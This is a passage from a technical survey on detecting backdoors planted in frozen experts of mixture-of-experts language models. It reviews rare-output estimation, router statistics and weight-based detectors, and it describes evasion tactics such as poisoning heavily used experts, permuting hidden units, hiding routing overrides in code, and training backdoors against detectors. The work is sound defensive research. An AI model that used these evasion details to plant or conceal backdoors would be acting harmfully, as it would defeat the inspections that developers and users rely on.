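These figures assume that exactly one pair works and that a near miss has no effect. They also assume that the inspector tries one pair per prompt, places it where the backdoor can respond to it, and recognises the attacker's output. Recognising the output is easy if it is an insult but hard if it is a slightly slanted opinion.

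The search is much shorter if near-matches also work. If ten tokens work in each position, perhaps because the backdoor also responds to other spellings or related words, then 100 pairs work, and random picking finds one after about 10 million prompts on average, which takes 28 hours. If the first token alone produces even a small measurable rise in the probability of the attacker's output, the inspector can find the two tokens one after the other in at most 64,000 prompts, which takes less than eleven minutes. Guided searches for triggers rely on partial responses of this kind.

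The inspector can also put many candidate triggers into one prompt. A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 999 adjacent pairs, so in principle about a million such prompts could cover every pair. However, each prompt would take longer to process, and the backdoor might not respond to a trigger surrounded by nonsense. The search could therefore take more or less than 118 days. An attacker could make it take far too long to be practical by choosing a longer trigger and training the model to ignore near-matches.

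### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Several research groups have tried to measure rare failures without waiting for them to happen. None of the studies below tested a model with a poisoned expert, so their usefulness here depends on whether their assumptions hold for such a model.

Angell and colleagues start from a known request and estimate the probability of a harmful response to it. They make an unsafe version of the model by steering it, which means adding a vector to its internal activations that makes harmful responses more likely. They then sample responses $x_1,\ldots,x_k$ from the unsafe version and correct for the steering:

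$$\hat{Q}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Here $p$ is the probability of a response under the original version, $q$ is its probability under the unsafe version, and $h$ is 1 if a classifier judges the response harmful and 0 otherwise. Statisticians call this importance sampling. If half of 500 responses from the unsafe version are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times less likely under the original, the estimate is $0.5/5{,}000$, or one in 10,000. Sampling 500 responses from the original would probably have produced no harmful ones.

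The method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Brute-force sampling used 10,000 responses per request, and the comparison excluded requests for which none of those responses were harmful. Estimates far below 1 in 10,000, including the one-in-a-million figure for Phi-4, were therefore not checked directly.

Importance sampling could help detect harmful compliance that safe experts have diluted. Two assembled models may both refuse nearly every request when they answer once, even if one is much more likely to comply than the other, and importance sampling could measure the difference. The inspector would need the weights, a reliable classifier and an honest model for comparison, since honest fine-tuning may also make harmful responses more likely. The method helps much less with a backdoor, because it only estimates the risk for requests the inspector already has.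 If none of them contains the trigger, the estimate will correctly be low even though the model has a backdoor.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict from a small test how a model will respond to a much larger number of requests, including ones the developer hasn't tried. For each request they test, they measure an elicitation probability, the probability that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of requests increases.

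Let $p_n$ be the elicitation probability that only one request in $n$ exceeds. The forecast assumes that $-\log(-\log p_n)$ rises roughly in a straight line with $\log n$ once $n$ is large enough. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten riskiest requests in the test and extend it to larger $n$. Suppose, for example, that $p_{100}=0.001$ and $p_{1{,}000}=0.01$. The tenfold increase in requests multiplies $-\log p_n$ by two thirds, from 6.9 to 4.6. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 2.05, which gives $p_{100{,}000}\approx0.13$. The developer would then expect about one request in 100,000 to have more than a 13% chance of success, even though 999 out of every 1,000 have a chance of at most 1%.

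They tested this on Claude models from 2024, with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, it was that close 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, was too low 72% of the time. The largest deployments they simulated had about a thousand times as many requests as the test.

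Jones and colleagues assume that the test requests and the later ones come from the same distribution, and that nobody adapts their requests to the model. A backdoor violates both assumptions. It also breaks the regularity the forecast relies on, because the risk doesn't build gradually towards the trigger. The ten riskiest requests in a trigger-free test may all have tiny elicitation probabilities that fall on a line, but extending that line won't predict an isolated input where the probability jumps to 1. If near-matches partly activate the backdoor, some of the jump becomes a gradual rise, which a forecast might detect if the test happened to include near-matches.

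### When an attacker chose the rare input

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, has studied a version of the problem that is closer to backdoors. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) precisely specify a distribution of inputs and ask how often a model will produce a given output that is too rare to see by sampling. They care about such small probabilities because a change in the inputs can make the rare event common. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

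Wu and Hilton's experiments use transformers with one to four layers, and the rare event is that a particular token becomes the most probable next token. They compared two methods. One searches for inputs that cause the event and applies a correction like the one above. The other fits a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolates its tail. Both did better than plain sampling, and the search did better than the extrapolation.

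Parulekar and Liu (2026) cast doubt on that ranking in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, which reused the same models and data. For events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, they found that the search often failed to find any input that caused the event, and so estimated its probability as zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which they knew from running more than four billion inputs. An inspector wouldn't know the true probabilities, so couldn't make the same adjustment. For someone looking for a backdoor, a false zero is the worst error because it suggests that there is no backdoor.

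Parulekar and Liu's own method splits the rare event into a series of less rare ones. For example, a one-in-a-billion event can be split into nine successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten. At each step, the method keeps the activations that have come closest to producing the target token, copies them, varies the copies slightly and raises the threshold. On the one-layer and four-layer models, its estimates were less biased than those from the older extrapolation, but its errors varied more from token to token. The extrapolation tends to overestimate the probability, so it may still suit an inspector who would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a real fault.

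Both methods fit a distribution to the activations from a sample of inputs. If the sample lacks the trigger, it also lacks any unusual activations the trigger causes in the poisoned expert. The fitted distribution then describes ordinary variation, and there is little reason to expect its tail to give the right probability to activations that only the trigger can produce. The inspector also has to name the target token in advance, which is hard without knowing what the attacker wants.

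Even a perfect estimate of how often a backdoor's output appears might not show whether the model has one. Suppose the inspector inserts a random pair of tokens into each prompt, and one pair in 1.02 billion activates a backdoor. The output then appears about once in a billion prompts. A clean model could produce the same output equally often if many inputs each had a small chance of causing it. The two models have the same average risk, but only the first lets an attacker trigger the output at will. To tell them apart, the inspector needs to know whether the risk is concentrated on a few inputs, which the average doesn't show.

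The most ambitious proposal is to calculate rare probabilities from the weights without running any inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this for simple feed-forward networks. The method tracks the averages, spread and more detailed statistics of the activations from layer to layer. Using about as much computation as running 5,695 sampled inputs, it estimated probabilities near two in a million with a relative error below 30%. Plain sampling with the same amount of computation would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

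The method appeals to an inspector because it needs neither a trigger nor a lucky sample. But the networks had four hidden layers and random weights, and the guarantees don't extend to trained networks. Wu and colleagues list networks chosen by an adversary as an open problem. They expect a solution to require access to the adversary's process for choosing the weights, which the buyer of a frozen expert doesn't have.

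## Checking the router for unusual patterns

An inspector who has the weights can examine the router's choices as well as the model's answers. A poisoned expert affects a token only if the router selects that expert. The model already computes the router's scores for every token, so a single pass over ordinary text yields data on every expert in every layer. A poisoned expert might stand out because the router hardly ever selects it, or selects it for unexpected tokens.

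### Confirming that the model uses its own router

The router's scores are informative only if the program that runs the model follows them. In *Who Speaks for the Trigger?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) present a backdoor called BadSwitch that restricts the router's choice. They trained the hidden behaviour into a group of experts in each layer. The model may choose only from that group when an input contains the trigger, and from all the experts otherwise. Code outside the router must therefore recognise the trigger and impose the restriction.

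The paper, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, claims that BadSwitch is very hard to detect because routing is so hard to interpret. The evidence for this is thin. Zhao and colleagues tested only two defences, a filter for words that make a text improbable and retraining on clean data, and only on Switch Transformer, an older model with eight experts per block. The backdoor still worked on 65.0% to 94.1% of triggered inputs, but neither defence involves examining the routing or the code, where the restriction would be easiest to see. BadSwitch also sometimes lowered ordinary accuracy. On a Qwen model, accuracy on news topics fell from 88.9% to 75.0%, which a developer who ran that benchmark could notice.

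Wang and colleagues tested an adapted version of BadSwitch without the restriction, running three models with their ordinary routers and no outside signal that an input contained the trigger. The average success rate was between 0% and 15.7% on every task, because the routers didn't reliably select the trained experts. This suggests that much of BadSwitch's strength comes from the extra code, but it doesn't show that every backdoor of this kind needs such code. When Zhao and colleagues enlarged the target group on Switch Transformer to all eight experts, which removes the restriction, the backdoor still worked on 87.0% of triggered inputs.

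An inspector who downloads a model can rule out an override in the code by loading the weights into a standard implementation and discarding any program that came with them. Comparing the two programs' outputs on test prompts is a weaker check, because they would differ only on a prompt that contains the trigger. Customers of a hosted service can do neither check. In one scenario Zhao and colleagues describe, a company runs a review-writing assistant and secretly sells favourable reviews through it, so whoever plants the backdoor also controls the routing code.

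The router's weights need checking too. If a model is supposed to be a version of a public release, the inspector can compare its router weights directly with those of the release. This comparison would catch an attack that alters only the routers, like the one on OLMoE described earlier, but would miss the attack of Wang and colleagues. *Trigger the Straggler* (2026) presents another router attack, which trains a clean router to favour chosen experts when it sees a trigger. The training also runs the clean and poisoned routers on the same ordinary text, presumably to keep their choices similar. If their choices do stay similar, statistics from ordinary prompts would look normal even though the weights no longer matched. A mismatch in the weights proves only that somebody trained the router, possibly for legitimate reasons.

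### What to record

The test text should cover the experts' advertised tasks, plus general conversation, code, several languages and harmful requests, because the router may rarely use an expert on one kind of text but use it often on another. The inspector saves every router's scores for each token. A model with four experts in each of 28 layers produces 112 scores per token, which take up about 224 megabytes per million tokens at two bytes per score.

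The simplest statistic is the usage rate, the share of tokens for which the router selects a given expert. Over $M$ tokens, the usage rate of expert $i$ in one layer is

$$r_i=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[\,i\in T_t\,],$$

where $T_t$ is the set of experts selected for token $t$, and the bracket counts as 1 if expert $i$ belongs to it and 0 otherwise. Since the router selects $k$ experts per token, the rates in a layer add up to $k$, and an even split would give each expert a rate of $k/N$. That is 25% in Mixtral, which selects two experts out of eight, and 12.5% in OLMoE, which selects eight out of 64.

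A usage rate counts selections but ignores how much weight each expert received and where in the text it happened. For that, the inspector can average the gating weight separately at each position in the response. Over $R$ responses, the average weight of expert $i$ on the token at position $t$ is

$$\bar g_i(t)=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} g_i(x_{r,t}),$$

where $x_{r,t}$ is the vector that reaches the layer at position $t$ of response $r$. The position matters because an attack may need to influence only a few tokens. Suppose an expert has a weight of 0.40 on the first four tokens of a 122-token response and 0.25 on the rest. Its average over the whole response is 0.255, which looks perfectly ordinary.

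Routing entropy measures how evenly the router spreads its preferences over the experts for one token. It uses the gate probabilities $p_i$, the softmax over all $N$ scores:

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i\log p_i.$$

Entropy is close to 0 when one expert has nearly all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, $\log N$, when all experts are equally likely. The four gate probabilities in the earlier example, 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03, have an entropy of 1.01, compared with a maximum of 1.39. A trigger that pushed tokens strongly towards one expert would lower the entropy at those tokens.

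The inspector then needs something to compare these numbers with. A user who suspects an altered release can run the same text through the original. A developer who assembled a model from donors has no clean version, but can make a rough one by replacing the suspect expert's feed-forward networks with the base model's and retraining the routers. This is practical when only the routers need training, as in Kim and colleagues' work. Without a reference model, the inspector can only compare the expert with others in the same layer.

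Both models must process the same text, including the same responses. A clean model might begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sorry" and a poisoned one with "Sure", and a router could send these words to different experts even in a clean model. To avoid this, the inspector can feed both models a fixed response and record the routing as they process it.

### How poisoning changed the routing

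Kim and colleagues measured the gating weight of MoEvil's mathematics expert on the first four tokens of harmful responses. The average weight exceeded 0.33 in 11 of the Llama model's 28 layers, whereas an even split among four experts would give 0.25. The increase over a model with only honest experts was largest in the middle layers and some upper ones, so averaging over all 28 layers would make it look smaller.

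They chose 0.33 because an expert with more than a third of the gate probability is certain to be among the top two of four. If two others had larger shares, the three together would exceed 1. This holds only for a single token, so an average above 0.33 can include tokens for which the router didn't select the expert. The honest model also almost never gives harmful responses, so if the two models wrote different openings, some of the gap may come from the difference in wording.

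Anyone can repeat this measurement, since lists of harmful requests are public. But the assembled Llama model complies with most of those requests, so a user can tell that something is wrong without looking at the routing. The routing helps identify which expert is responsible, which is mainly useful to someone who has the finished model and can't test the donors on their own. In the default Llama model, the preference baseline would probably leave a weaker pattern, because the safe code expert draws tokens away from it.

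A benign expert can also receive high router weight at the start of a response to a harmful request. A developer who adds an expert to handle refusals wants it to have high weight there, and Kim and colleagues built such a defensive expert by adapting their own attack to safe responses. High weight on those first tokens shows that an expert has influence there, but the inspector must still find out whether it leads the model to comply or to refuse.

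Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison for backdoors. They took 500 ordinary prompts, inserted the trigger into a copy of each, and ran both versions through the backdoored model. The table gives averages over all prompt tokens at the layer with the two altered experts.

| Model | Gate probability of the altered pair | Change, in percentage points | Usage rate of each altered expert |
|---|---|---|---|
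| Mixtral | 24.27% to 24.77% | +0.51 | 19.58% to 22.82%; 22.35% to 21.03% |
| OLMoE | 1.92% to 2.21% | +0.29 | 1.87% to 7.80%; 0.30% to 1.14% |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 2.49% to 2.86% | +0.37 | 2.83% to 3.15%; 2.98% to 7.56% |

(The Mixtral change differs from the rounded figures by 0.01.)

The gate probabilities hardly change when the trigger is present, and one of the Mixtral experts is selected slightly less often. The usage rates of two experts, one in OLMoE and one in DeepSeek-MoE, rise much more clearly. An OLMoE expert is selected if it ranks among the top eight of 64, so a small gain in probability can be enough.

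These averages are small partly because the trigger is only two tokens long. If the router always sent both trigger tokens to the same expert, that expert's usage rate in a 33-token prompt would rise by about six percentage points, which is close to the rise in OLMoE. The effect on the trigger tokens was far stronger. In a separate test, each of the three models sent at least one trigger token to at least one altered expert in all 200 triggered prompts.

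An inspector who doesn't know the trigger can't make this comparison, because they have no triggered copy of the prompt. Looking for single prompts that use a rare expert doesn't solve the problem. In OLMoE, the router sends ordinary tokens to one of the two altered experts up to 2.2% of the time. At that rate, if the router's choice for each token were independent of the others, about half of ordinary 31-token prompts would use one of the two at least once. In Mixtral, where each altered expert handles about a fifth of ordinary tokens, nearly every prompt would.

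A clean reference model is of limited help, even to an inspector who somehow has the trigger, because the attack uses a trigger that the unmodified router already sends to the chosen pair of experts. Before Wang and colleagues altered any expert, trigger tokens reached that pair in all 600 news articles for Mixtral and OLMoE and in 593 of 600 for DeepSeek-MoE. The original release would therefore route the trigger almost the same way as the poisoned model. The two models differ mostly in what the experts do with the tokens they receive.

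### Why low use is weak evidence

The attack favours experts that the target task seldom uses, so an inspector might start with the least-used ones. Flagging the bottom two in every layer would produce 64 suspects in Mixtral and 32 in OLMoE. At most two of them would be poisoned, and possibly none, because an expert's usage depends on the text. One of the two OLMoE experts that Wang and colleagues chose for their summarising test handled 4.5% of tokens in ordinary instructions, ranking 55th of 64, but 72.3% in summarising, ranking first. An inspector who tested only summaries would have suspected it least.

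The attacker doesn't have to choose rarely used experts. Wang and colleagues also planted backdoors in heavily used experts of Mixtral and OLMoE. These worked on 84.5% to 100% of triggered inputs, depending on the model and task, compared with 97.8% to 100% for backdoors in the least-used experts. An attacker who expected inspectors to look for rarely used experts could switch to busy ones with a modest drop in success rate, or none. On the news-topic task with Mixtral, backdoors in the busy experts worked slightly more often.

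Heavy use isn't suspicious by itself either. When Kim and colleagues trained the router without load balancing, the safe code expert dominated the others. In designs like FlexOlmo, mismatched router scores can also cause an unpoisoned expert to be used unusually heavily. Training the router with strong balancing makes all the experts look equally used, whatever they contain.

Monitoring usage in live traffic has the same problem. Wang and colleagues considered a user who computes usage rates over 800 film reviews, all containing the trigger, which is the easiest case for detection. Even then, the altered experts were used less than the median expert in their layer. Real traffic would contain far fewer triggers. If one prompt in 1,000 had one, the OLMoE expert whose usage rises from 1.87% to 7.80% on prompts with the trigger would have an overall usage rate of about 1.876%.

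Ordinary changes in what users ask for would hide a rise of that size. For example, the expert that handles 4.5% of tokens in instructions and 72.3% in summaries would see its usage rise by about 0.007 percentage points if one prompt in 10,000 changed from an instruction to a summary and all prompts were equally long. That is slightly more than the trigger adds in the calculation above. A longer recording would reduce random error, but it wouldn't show whether the trigger or a change in requests caused the rise. With more than a thousand experts in OLMoE, some will also look odd by chance in any recording.

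### Building a detector from routing

A limited search for detectors published in 2025 and 2026 found none that looks at which experts the router selects to find backdoors. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026), a study of hidden text and backdoors, includes a step called routing inspection, but this appears to measure how much attention a model gives to a stretch of text. The closest match is an audit that Wang and colleagues ran on their own attack.

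One experiment tested whether an inspector with a trusted copy of Mixtral could use routing to tell a backdoored version from one fine-tuned on the same task without a backdoor. One score measured how far the gate probabilities had moved from those of the trusted copy, and another measured how much the experts' selection frequencies had changed. The thresholds were set using 100 clean prompts, and the test used 200 others.

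Neither score distinguished the backdoored model from the honest one. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen score from the backdoored model is higher than one from the honest model, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. It was 0.427 for the gate probabilities and 0.494 for the selection frequencies. At thresholds meant to flag 5% of the honest model's scores, both methods flagged the honest model more often than the backdoored one. The rates were 6.0% and 3.0% respectively for the gate probabilities, and 9.0% and 7.5% for the selection frequencies.

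A likely reason is that fine-tuning changes routing whether or not the data contain poison. Both versions had altered attention, so their routers received different vectors even though the routers' own weights were unchanged. The size of the experts' outputs separated the two versions much better, with an AUROC of 0.883, but output size is a property of the experts rather than the routing. Individual triggered inputs were also hard to recognise. A score that combined the routing measures with output size had an AUROC of 0.576 and flagged 9% of triggered inputs and 5% of clean ones. All these figures come from one model and one task, so routing measures might work better elsewhere.

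A more elaborate detector could combine many routing features, and some evidence from hallucination detection suggests this can work. Fonseca, Rodrigues and Romano (2026), in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals*, used a classifier that combined routing features with measurements of attention and internal activations to detect hallucinations (plausible but false statements) in answers from OLMoE and Gemma 4. Its AUROC, averaged over five sets of questions, was 0.882 on OLMoE and 0.912 on Gemma 4.

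The single features were much less dependable. Routing entropy had an AUROC of 0.565 on OLMoE, hardly better than guessing, and 0.327 on Gemma 4, where a rule that flagged high-entropy answers would have flagged correct answers more often than false ones. A measure of how evenly an answer spreads over the experts had an AUROC of 0.824 on Gemma 4 but only 0.599 on OLMoE. An inspector can't assume that a threshold, or even the direction of an effect, will hold from one model to the next.

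Recording all of these signals made generation take about 2.5 times as long. Much of the slowdown probably comes from measurements other than the router's scores, such as those Fonseca and colleagues took from each selected expert's output. A check limited to the scores should slow generation much less.

The harder problem is finding examples to learn from. Fonseca and colleagues had another language model label answers as true or false, and false answers are common in ordinary use, but an inspector looking for a backdoor has no triggered inputs to label. Harmful outputs under unusual routing wouldn't be reliable examples of poisoning either. *Sparse Models, Sparse Safety* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, ICML 2026) found that clean models also have routes that turn safe answers into harmful ones.

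The inspector could plant backdoors in copies of a clean model and train a classifier on those. The training set would also need copies fine-tuned without a backdoor, or the classifier might learn to recognise fine-tuning instead of poisoning. Even then, it would learn the routing of the inspector's own backdoors. An attacker who picks experts that handle more tokens, or a trigger that the clean router already sends to the chosen expert, could produce routing that is absent from the training set or matches normal routing.

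## Inspecting the weights of a frozen expert

Unlike routing statistics, the weights of a frozen expert do not depend on the text an inspector runs, so an inspector can study them without knowing the trigger. One examination applies to every model that uses the same file.

### What a matching hash proves

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash, and changing even one bit produces a different hash. With a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. An inspector can therefore record the hash of an expert's weights after examining them and recompute it before each release. If the hashes match, the weights have not changed since the inspection.

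This also works inside the assembled model, where the developer can hash each of the expert's weight matrices separately and compare the hashes with those from the donor's file. Converting the weights to a lower precision is harmless but changes every hash, so the developer should then convert the examined file in the same way and compare again.

A matching hash proves only that the file hasn't changed since somebody recorded the hash. If a supplier poisons an expert and then publishes its hash, every download will match. Hashes are more useful for the base model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) assumes that an attacker can't alter the base because its weights are public and anyone can verify them by hash. An expert is a new file with no trusted original. A signed record of who uploaded it doesn't show that it is clean. But if the expert later turns out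 to be poisoned, the signature identifies the supplier, and other developers can use the hash to find the same file in their own models.

### Subtracting the base model

If the inspector has the base model that the supplier started from, they can subtract its weights from the expert's, one matrix at a time:

$$\Delta W=W_{\text{expert}}-W_{\text{base}}.$$

The result is everything that fine-tuning did to that matrix. Its overall size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, called the Frobenius norm. Its main directions come from singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into simple parts that each respond to one input direction and write to one output direction. Here is a small example:

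$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The left part responds only to the component of the input along (1, 1), and it writes only to the first output. The right part responds only to the component along (1, −1) and writes only to the second output. The singular value of each part is the factor by which it stretches an input in its own direction. These are $3\sqrt2\approx4.24$ and $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, so the left part accounts for 75% of their sum. Any matrix can be split in this way:

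$$\Delta W=\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is a singular value, $v_i$ is the input direction and $u_i$ is the output direction. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions.

Inspectors look at the largest singular values because a backdoor is a simple rule (if this phrase appears, do that), and fine-tuning might implement such a rule with a few strong directions. But harmless fine-tuning can also teach simple rules, such as always ending an answer in a fixed format.

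Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used this decomposition on ordinary fine-tuned models. For the last attention matrix and the last feed-forward matrix in each layer, they took the 20 strongest output directions of the weight difference. While the model was running, they flagged inputs that aligned unusually with any of these directions. This caught at least 93% of triggered requests by the end of the response in eight of nine setups, and 66.7% in the ninth. The false positive rates were at most 0.70%, but they measure how often ordinary inputs were flagged, not how often the method would reject a clean expert.

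The strongest directions of an unpoisoned model also reflect what it learned. In well-known instruction-tuned models, Zhong and Raghunathan found directions for mathematics, emoji and prompt-writing for the image generator Midjourney. Most of the strong directions in a donated mathematics expert would presumably concern mathematics, whether or not the supplier had poisoned it.

An inspector can also translate the directions into words without running the suspect model. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, used the base model to estimate which words become more likely when a layer's output moves slightly in a given direction. They built five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, trained one in two ways, and made a stealthier variant of each, which gave 12 settings. In 11 of them, their best method ranked a word that named the backdoor among its top ten.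 They had chosen that word in advance for scoring, though, and a real inspector would have to recognise it in the lists.

They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections when compared with the base model alone also appeared in the controls. One was the high rank of the trigger, because a model learns to recognise an unusual phrase seen in training even if the phrase doesn't switch anything on. An expert trained on contracts or medical notes would have learned many such phrases. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) likewise found anomalies in the weights after benign adaptation and concluded that they don't establish malicious intent by themselves. The inspector therefore has to put a suspicious word into prompts to see whether it changes the model's behaviour.

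A supplier can also disrupt the subtraction by reordering the thousands of hidden units in a feed-forward network. Reordering them consistently in all the network's matrices leaves its output unchanged, but the subtraction then pairs most units with the wrong ones. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that this hid their backdoors from the weight-based methods. An inspector would probably notice the reordering, because the difference would be about as large as the weights, and could then try to restore the order by matching each unit to the most similar one in the base model.

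Training only the matrices that take a layer's input also hid the backdoors, so the inspector should examine all of an expert's matrices. A donor based on Llama-3.2-3B has three matrices in each of its 28 feed-forward networks. Decomposing all 84 should take an ordinary computer a few hours at most.

### Comparing an expert with its peers

Subtracting the base model's weights from an expert's shows how much the expert changed, but not whether a change of that size is unusual. The inspector needs other fine-tuned versions of the same base model to judge that. In an assembled model, the other donors' experts are the obvious comparison, but one of four experts will always have the largest change, even if none is poisoned.

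More generally, suppose the inspector has $n$ clean references and flags the suspect if it scores higher than all of them. If the suspect is also clean and comes from the same population, each of the $n+1$ models is equally likely to score highest, so the false positive rate is

$$\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

If a test flags any expert whose weights are more extreme than those of every reference expert, its false-positive rate with five references is 17%. Lowering the rate to 1% takes 99 references. The rate would be higher in practice, because a specialist in biomedicine and three specialists in other subjects don't come from the same population.

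Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, shows how much peers can help. The method measures how strongly the weight difference in the early layers responds to each token in the vocabulary. The raw scores are almost useless, since the token rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Most of the pattern comes from the base model. Khilar therefore compares each token's score $s_t$ with its average $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $d_t$ in a few clean fine-tuned models:

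$$z_t=\frac{s_t-\mu_t}{d_t}.$$

A token that scores 8.0 has an ordinary $z_t$ of 1 if its clean average is 7.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A token that scores only 3.0 has $z_t=10$ if its clean average is 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2.

Khilar tested the method on 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, and the highest-ranked token was part of the trigger every time. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. The method needs no poisoned examples, and about five clean models are enough, even if they were trained on different tasks.

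But the method always ranks some token first, so the inspector still needs a threshold to decide whether the model is poisoned. The first version flagged two of six clean models, apparently because their training recipes differed from those of the references. After Khilar rescaled all the differences to a typical size, the method flagged none of the six, but six models are too few to rule out a false positive rate as high as 39%. The training task was also artificial, and Khilar makes no claim about models much larger than a billion parameters.

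An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar trained eight backdoored models to keep this score low, and the method didn't rank the trigger first in any of them. The backdoors still worked every time, and ordinary accuracy was unchanged.

Lelle tried simpler statistics on LoRA adapters. LoRA reduces the compute and memory needed for fine-tuning by freezing the model's original matrices and training two thin matrices for each, whose product is added to the original. An adapter is the file that holds these thin matrices. Their product is the weight difference, so the inspector doesn't have to subtract anything. An adapter's rank is the maximum number of independent directions in each of its updates.

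Lelle's adapters classified prompts as harmless or as injections, which are attempts to override a model's instructions. The useful statistic was how much the size of the update varied from one matrix to another. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, it perfectly separated four clean adapters from 30 whose training data included 15 to 24 poisoned examples each. Computing it took less than a second per adapter. However, the lowest poisoned value was only about 1% above the highest clean one, and a threshold set at the highest value from four clean adapters would wrongly flag a fifth clean adapter about 20% of the time.

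The separation disappeared on the version with seven billion parameters, where the AUROC was 0.645. The best of the 19 statistics caught only nine of 19 poisoned adapters without flagging any of the four clean ones. Some of the ten it missed had backdoors that barely worked, but even adapters with attack success rates above 90% overlapped with the clean ones. The random seed, which sets an adapter's starting values and the order of its training data, affected the statistic more than the poison did.

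Legitimate training choices can have a similar effect. When Lelle applied the threshold for rank-16 adapters to rank-32 adapters, the threshold flagged every clean one. An inspector comparing experts needs experts that were trained in much the same way, but suppliers may not reveal how they trained theirs.

One of Lelle's results is more encouraging for detecting poisoned experts. In the smaller Qwen model, poisoning increased the average size of the updates by 1.9% to 2.9% in the feed-forward matrices, compared with 0.4% to 1.4% in attention. But an inspector could easily miss an increase this small without knowing how long the supplier trained the expert or on how much data.

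### Training a classifier on weights

An inspector can use a classifier to find differences between clean and poisoned weights instead of choosing one statistic. They fine-tune many copies of the base model, some on clean data and some on poisoned data, and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart from their weights. They then set a threshold on copies left out of training and apply the classifier to the suspect.

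Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, did this with only 20 numbers per adapter. They calculated five quantities for the update to each of the four attention matrices in one layer, including the largest singular value and its share of the total (the 75% in the example above). For each of three base models with two to three billion parameters, they used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters to train the classifier and set its threshold. The poisoned adapters were trained on datasets with 1%, 3% or 5% poisoned examples.

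All three classifiers correctly classified all 50 clean and 50 poisoned test adapters. With only 50 clean adapters, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 5.8%. The test was also fairly easy, because its poisoned adapters used the same two triggers as the training set and its clean adapters covered four of the training set's eight tasks. It didn't include a clean adapter for a new speciality, the case most likely to cause a false alarm.

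The sign of poisoning in the weights doesn't seem to be consistent across studies. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that poisoned updates are concentrated in fewer directions. Lelle found that measures of concentration did little better than chance and that the overall size of the update was far more useful. The two studies used different models, tasks and matrices, so they could both be right, but an inspector couldn't choose a single statistic in advance.

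Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, ran a much larger study, with 13,300 adapters. Their classifier reads the updates to the attention matrices directly instead of summarising them, which for Llama-2-7B means reading about a billion numbers per adapter. Its average accuracy was between 98.3% and 100% on the attacks it was trained to recognise, all of which poisoned 5% of the adapters' training data. In one test, it reached 97% accuracy after training on only 100 adapters, and 100% after training on 200.

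The accuracy usually dropped sharply when the attack was new. These are the detection accuracies for adapters that classify news, with one column for each attack used in training:

| Tested on | Trained on an inserted sentence | Trained on rare words | Trained on sentence structure | Trained on writing style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 98.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% | 50.0% |
| Rare words | 54.3% | 100% | 56.7% | 50.0% |
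| Sentence structure | 54.3% | 50.0% | 99.3% | 50.0% |
| Writing style | 64.3% | 50.0% | 95.3% | 100% |

In 11 of the 12 combinations with an unfamiliar attack, accuracy was between 50% and 64.3%. AUROC was often much better, reaching 0.965 in one of these weak cases. The classifier therefore still scored most poisoned adapters higher than clean ones, but its threshold was wrong. An inspector can't correct the threshold without examples of the new attack.

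Training on three attacks at once and averaging the weights of several classifiers raised accuracy on the fourth attack to 90–95%. Sun and colleagues report accuracy and AUROC but no false positive rates. If half of each test set was clean, as the many scores of exactly 50% suggest, a classifier with 90% accuracy could have a false positive rate anywhere from 0% to 20%.

They also tested attackers who adjust the weights of a finished adapter to fool the classifier, and concluded that this does considerable damage to the adapter. But in their own results, one moderate adjustment fooled the classifier 65% of the time, with ordinary accuracy unchanged at 97.1% and an average attack success rate of 79.1%. An attacker who needs only one working adapter would probably accept those results.

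### From adapters to whole experts

None of these classifiers has been shown to work on a mixture-of-experts model. Sun, Puertolas Merenciano, Lelle, Zhong, Khilar, Petrowitsch and their colleagues all studied models with a single feed-forward network per layer. It is not known whether the methods transfer to complete experts, and there are reasons to expect difficulties.

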